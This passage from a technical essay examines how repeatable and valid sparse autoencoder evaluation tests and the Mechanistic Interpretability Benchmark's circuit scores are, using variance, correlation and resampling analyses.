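| Automated interpretation | Descriptions of features predict when they fire | 0.839 | 0.5% | 0.016 |
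| Spurious correlation removal (SCR), 10 features | Deleting features removes a probe's bias | 0.174 | 4.4% | 0.031 |
| SCR, 500 features | As above | 0.351 | 6.2% | 0.086 |
| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP), 10 features | Deleting features harms the intended probe more than others | 0.025 | 39% | 0.039 |

Across all settings, the CV ranged from 0.1% for sae-probes with two features to 39% for TPP with its default of ten. At that default, two SAEs would have to differ by 0.039 before a researcher could trust the difference, but this SAE's total score was only 0.025. TPP is at a disadvantage because it subtracts the damage to unrelated probes from the damage to the intended one. RAVEL benefits from averaging two scores whose errors almost cancel, though each has a CV above 2%.

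The last column comes from a short calculation. If single runs have variance σ², the difference between two of them has variance 2σ². Chanin estimated σ from only five runs, as s, so the multiplier comes from the t distribution with four degrees of freedom. It is 2.78 instead of the usual 1.96:

smallest trustworthy difference = 2.78 × √2 × s ≈ 3.93 s

If two SAEs differ by 0.005 on sae-probes with five features, a researcher shouldn't call one better, because the threshold is 0.008.

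Averaging S runs of each SAE replaces √2 with √(2/S) and raises the degrees of freedom to 2S − 2. The threshold is then 2.27 s for three runs and 1.46 s for five. Chanin's paper gives roughly 1.6 s and 1.0 s. These are lower than its own formula gives, so using them would mean treating more chance differences as real.

The threshold is also meant for a single comparison. Ten equally good SAEs form 45 pairs, and about two would exceed the threshold by chance. The threshold also covers only noise in the test. A claim that one SAE design is better than another must also allow for random variation in training, which was held constant across these five runs.

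### Very different SAEs and similar ones

Chanin next trained four deliberately different SAEs and scored each at 28 checkpoints. To measure how well a test separated them, Chanin divided the spread between the SAEs' average scores by the jitter in a single SAE's score from one checkpoint to the next. The ratio was 14 for reconstruction error, 5 to 7 for sae-probes, and 1.8 for automated interpretation. SCR with small numbers of features reached 3.5 to 3.9, about twice the ratio for automated interpretation, even though SCR's CV was roughly nine times as high. A low CV is therefore poor evidence that a test can distinguish SAEs.

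The ratio doesn't show whether a test puts the SAEs in the right order. TPP and SCR scores fell during training for all four SAEs when the tests deleted 50 or more features. SCR scores also fell for two of the four at the default of ten deleted features. In the worse case, the score fell by 0.065 per billion tokens, or about 0.09 over the run, which is three times the smallest trustworthy difference.

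Chanin treats the decline as a clear sign of a bad test. That interpretation is open to some doubt, because training mainly rewards an SAE for reconstructing activations, and an SAE could get better at that while getting worse at isolating concepts. Settling the question requires data with known features.

The harder comparison involved four variants of one design, the Matryoshka SAE, which learns to rebuild activations from nested subsets of its features as well as from all of them. The variants differed only in how many subsets each training step used. Chanin trained each variant from three seeds, scored the 12 SAEs at nine checkpoints, and calculated for each measure

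share = V_variant / (V_variant + V_seed + V_checkpoint)

where V_variant is the variance between variants, V_seed the variance between training seeds of the same variant, and V_checkpoint the variance within a training run. The share resembles an ICC. In simulations of pure noise it exceeded 0.20 less than once in a thousand trials, so Chanin used 0.20 as the cut-off.

Only 7 of 34 measures passed. Four were basic measures such as reconstruction error. The other three, with shares between 0.25 and 0.27, were sae-probes with one feature, sae-probes with five features, and RAVEL. Another 12 measures showed weak evidence of a difference, and 15 showed none.

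Passing this gate shows that a measure responds to the variants, but its ranking from a single run may still be wrong. Across the three seeds, two different variants scored best on sae-probes with one feature, and the same happened on RAVEL. On sae-probes with five features, the same variant scored best every time, but a different one scored best on the reconstruction measures. On nine of the 34 measures, each seed produced a different winner. Chanin rightly gives that count little weight, since four equally good variants would produce three different winners 38% of the time.

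The tests also agreed with each other only when the choice was easy. Their rankings had an average correlation of 0.44 on the four different SAEs and 0.08 on the four similar ones. Researchers usually compare similar SAEs, such as versions of one design with slightly different settings.

### Repeatable and wrong

To test whether the scores reflect quality, Chanin used artificial activations from *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026). Each activation is the sum of a few feature directions from a known set of 16,384. About two thirds of the features form trees in which a feature can fire only if its parent does, as "poodle" might require "dog". The rest fire independently.

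Chanin trained 35 SAEs with 4,096 features each, using five designs at seven levels of sparsity. The measure of true quality matches each SAE direction to a known feature and averages the cosines. The table shows how each test's ranking of the 35 SAEs correlated with this measure, using features that the SAEs had room to learn, and how its score changed during training on the real model:

| Test | Correlation with true quality | Score during training |
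|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, 16 features, single concepts | 0.49 | Rises |
| Sparse probing, 16 features, combined concepts | 0.87 | Rises |
| TPP, 10 features | −0.03 | Rises |
| TPP, 500 features | 0.60 | Falls |
| SCR, 10 features | 0.65 | Falls for two of four SAEs |
| SCR, 500 features | −0.64 | Falls |

SCR with 500 features tends to rank better SAEs lower. Repeating the measurement would reduce random error and make a researcher more confident in the wrong choice. Even with ten features, a perfect SAE built from the true directions scored below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs.

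The case against TPP is less simple, because with 500 features its scores do follow true quality. But they follow quality even more closely (0.71) on features that the SAEs lacked the capacity to learn, where they shouldn't follow it. TPP with 500 features is also very repeatable on the real model, with a CV of 2.8%. The same Matryoshka variant came out best for all three seeds, even though TPP scores were falling as training went on.

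Chanin also tried other versions of the artificial data, and SCR's correlation with true quality ranged from 0.90 to −0.10. Each correlation comes from only five SAEs, so chance may explain part of the range. The main results deserve more weight because they come from 35 SAEs.

Sparse probing fails less severely. Probes using 16 features detected single concepts with an accuracy above 0.99 for nearly every trained SAE, although the SAEs' true quality ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. The test is too easy to distinguish good SAEs from mediocre ones, much as Stroop task scores vary too little between people to distinguish them.

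The most repeatable tests can miss a fault that the worst ones detect. Sae-probes, for example, can't detect faults in an SAE's decoder. When Chanin shuffled the decoder's directions in an SAE for Gemma, the sae-probes score stayed at 0.881, because the test depends only on which features fire. The automated interpretation score didn't change either. RAVEL fell from 0.697 to 0.290, and the two discredited tests, TPP and SCR, fell to about zero.

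Chanin and Garriga-Alonso present their artificial data as a minimum requirement, because an SAE design that fails when activations really are sums of feature directions is unlikely to work on a language model. The same argument applies to tests of SAEs. A test that misjudges SAEs on such simple data is hard to trust elsewhere, though passing this check is weaker evidence than failing it. RAVEL and automated interpretation can't be checked this way because they need real text.

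### More datasets

Sae-probes was the most reliable test in the audit. Chanin attributes this to two differences from ordinary sparse probing. Sae-probes covers 113 datasets instead of 5, and it sets each probe's regularisation strength by cross-validation, which means trying several settings on held-out data. Chanin recommends similar changes to the other tests.

If the errors on different datasets were independent, going from 5 datasets to 113 would cut the standard deviation by a factor of √(113/5) = 4.8. With one feature, it fell further than that, from 0.009 to 0.001, but with five features it fell only from 0.003 to 0.002. On an SAE for Llama-3.1, it was 0.003 in both tests with one feature and fell from 0.004 to 0.003 with five. The number of datasets therefore can't be the whole explanation, and because the two changes were made together, nobody can tell how much each contributed.

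The larger gain was in separating the Matryoshka variants. With one-feature probes, differences between training seeds made up 71% of the variance in sparse probing and 8% in sae-probes, while the share due to the variants rose from 5% to 27%. This is probably because sparse probing uses only five datasets, so a feature that happens to match one concept well can raise an SAE's whole score, while such chance matches mostly average out over the 113 datasets in sae-probes.

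The gain wasn't uniform, since sae-probes with 16 features still gave a different winner for each seed. More datasets also don't make a metric more valid. Running SCR with 500 features on a thousand datasets would give a very precise ranking, but it would probably place the better SAEs near the bottom.

### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

*MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, compares many kinds of methods on four language models. One track scores circuits for four tasks: completing sentences about someone giving something, doing sums, answering multiple-choice questions and answering school science questions. The other track scores methods that locate a single concept, such as the carried digit in a sum. It uses the same tasks and adds questions about cities.

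A model and task enter the comparison only if the model performs the task well enough, which *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* defines as an accuracy of at least 75%. The benchmark includes Llama-3.1 on the giving sentences, although its accuracy there is 0.71 when it writes answers freely. Mueller and colleagues also report how often a model ranks the right answer above the listed alternatives, and Llama-3.1 scores 1.00 on that measure. If the rule uses this second measure for tasks with listed answers, it reproduces the benchmark's entire selection of circuit results. Researchers therefore need to know which accuracy the rule refers to before they can use it as a quality gate.

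The fixed counterfactuals give all methods the same test, but badly chosen ones mislead everyone. Mueller and colleagues looked for the carried digit in Llama-3.1 using pairs of sums that differed in whether there was a carry. One method seemed to find it in the middle layers, but in those pairs the carry also determined the tens digit of the answer, and the method failed completely on randomly chosen pairs. The benchmark therefore uses equal numbers of both kinds of pair.

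For circuits, the benchmark measures faithfulness f at ten sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the connections, and calculates two scores:

CPR = ∫ f(k) dk

CMD = ∫ |1 − f(k)| dk

where k is the share of connections in the circuit. CPR, the circuit performance ratio, rewards components that help the model answer correctly. It can exceed 1, because a circuit that omits unhelpful components can beat the full model. CMD, the circuit–model distance, rewards circuits that behave like the full model, and 0 is best.

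Both scores give large circuits most of the weight. Sizes between 50% and 100% make up half of the range being integrated, and sizes up to 1% make up a hundredth of it. A method whose circuits failed completely at every size up to 1% and were perfect from 2% upwards would have a CMD of 0.014, about the same as the leading methods' 0.01 on Llama-3.1's giving sentences. In GPT-2 small, 1% is about 325 connections, so differences between the small circuits that people can most easily study barely change the score.

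### What the benchmark separates

Mueller and colleagues give no error bars for their circuit scores, but they scored the same methods on a public and a private test set, which allows a rough check of how much the scores vary. The methods include ordinary EAP and two versions of EAP-IG, one that changes the model's input in steps and one that does the same to each layer's activations. Of these three methods' 33 CMD scores, 30 differ by no more than 0.01 between the two test sets.

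The scores are therefore very repeatable, and broad distinctions hold up. On GPT-2 small's giving sentences, the three methods score 0.02 to 0.03 on both sets, while methods that select whole components score 0.25 to 0.38 and random circuits score 0.75. But the three are nearly tied on this task and on Llama-3.1's giving sentences and sums. This is another form of the reliability paradox, since all good methods succeed on these tasks.

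EAP and the input version of EAP-IG differ more on the science questions, but EAP's scores are less stable there. On the easier science questions with Llama-3.1, both methods score 0.11 on the public set, while on the private set EAP scores 0.20 and the input version of EAP-IG scores 0.10. A researcher with only the public results would call the two methods equal.

CPR can change far more between the public and private sets. On the harder science questions, the input version of EAP-IG scores 0.98 on the public set and 0.31 on the private one, close to the 0.25 that random circuits score. Each set has 586 questions from the same source, so sampling alone is unlikely to explain the gap. Anyone who uses these scores should rerun them first.

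Exact activation patching, which measures each connection's effect without approximation, also gives odd results. It does very well on GPT-2 small but poorly on Qwen-2.5's giving sentences, where it scores 0.49 and both versions of EAP-IG score 0.02 or less. On the network with a planted circuit, it ranks the connections worse than random scores do (0.28 against 0.44). Mueller and colleagues suggest that they ran it on too few examples, and that effects measured one connection at a time may not predict the effect of removing many. Using too few examples would normally pull the ranking's score towards 0.5, so it doesn't explain the 0.28 well. Until somebody reruns exact patching on as many examples as the approximations, the benchmark can't show that the approximations are better.

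### The 2025 competition

Three teams entered eight methods in the circuit track of the 2025 competition. The organisers report notable gains but no clear winner, because the best method depended on which score was used. Averaging several methods' results did best on CPR. An approach that discards connections whose effect changes sign between samples did well on CMD overall, but it did worse than EAP for Llama-3.1 on multiple-choice questions, scoring 0.45 against EAP's 0.09.

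The results again have no error bars, and many scores are missing. The averaging methods have scores for only 3 of the 11 combinations of model and task. The organisers say that all the scores come from the private test set, but the baseline scores for older methods match the ones Mueller and colleagues published for the public set.

On GPT-2 small's giving sentences, three entries appear to improve on every older method in the table, with a CMD of 0.02 against 0.03 or more. On the private set, however, one version of EAP-IG had already scored 0.02 and exact patching 0.01, so the entries tied with or lost to existing methods on this task. Some of the CPR gains are larger and may be real, but without repeated runs nobody can calculate how large a CPR difference must be to be trustworthy.

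Papers often copy baseline scores from earlier work. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), for example, averages its own method's scores over three random seeds on Llama-3.1 but takes the scores of competing methods from the original benchmark paper. Repeating only the new method leaves the uncertainty in the baseline scores unknown.

### Whether a ranking survives resampling

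A researcher can test a ranking by repeatedly resampling the prompts with replacement, scoring every method on the same sample, and counting how often each method keeps its rank. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (Sarkar, 2026) did this for eight language models that extract the rules and conditions from a prompt. It ranked the models by how consistently they returned the same structure, using 3 to 22 prompts per model.

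The study could identify the worst model but not the best. The last-ranked model stayed last in 99% of the resamples, and the one above it kept its place in 86%. The top two models each kept their places in 68%, and the middle four in 27% to 48%. The study ranked language models, but a benchmark of interpretability methods has the same weakness if it uses few prompts and the methods perform similarly.

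Missing results can create a false difference. Two MiniMax models scored 0.96 and 0.70, but each scored a perfect 1.00 on the only two prompts both completed. Most of the gap came from the prompts they didn't share. The same could happen in the 2025 competition if anyone averages the available scores for each method.

Scoring all methods on the same prompts also makes comparisons more precise, because a hard sample lowers every method's score. If two methods' scores each have a standard error of 0.02 and their errors correlate at 0.9, the standard error of the difference is √(2 × 0.0004 × 0.1) = 0.009, compared with 0.028 for separate samples. Error bars on individual scores can therefore overlap even when one method is reliably better.

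Resampling prompts doesn't show how much results depend on the researcher's own choices. When Sarkar switched between two reasonable rules for combining repeated measurements, four of the eight scores changed. The choice of tasks can matter as much. *MIB*'s leaderboard averages scores over models and tasks. On the public test set, the input version of EAP-IG has the best average CMD of the three leading methods, at 0.068, and the activation version has the worst, at 0.095. Without Llama-3.1's scores on the two sets of science questions, the activation version comes first at 0.041, followed by the input version at 0.047 and ordinary EAP at 0.060.
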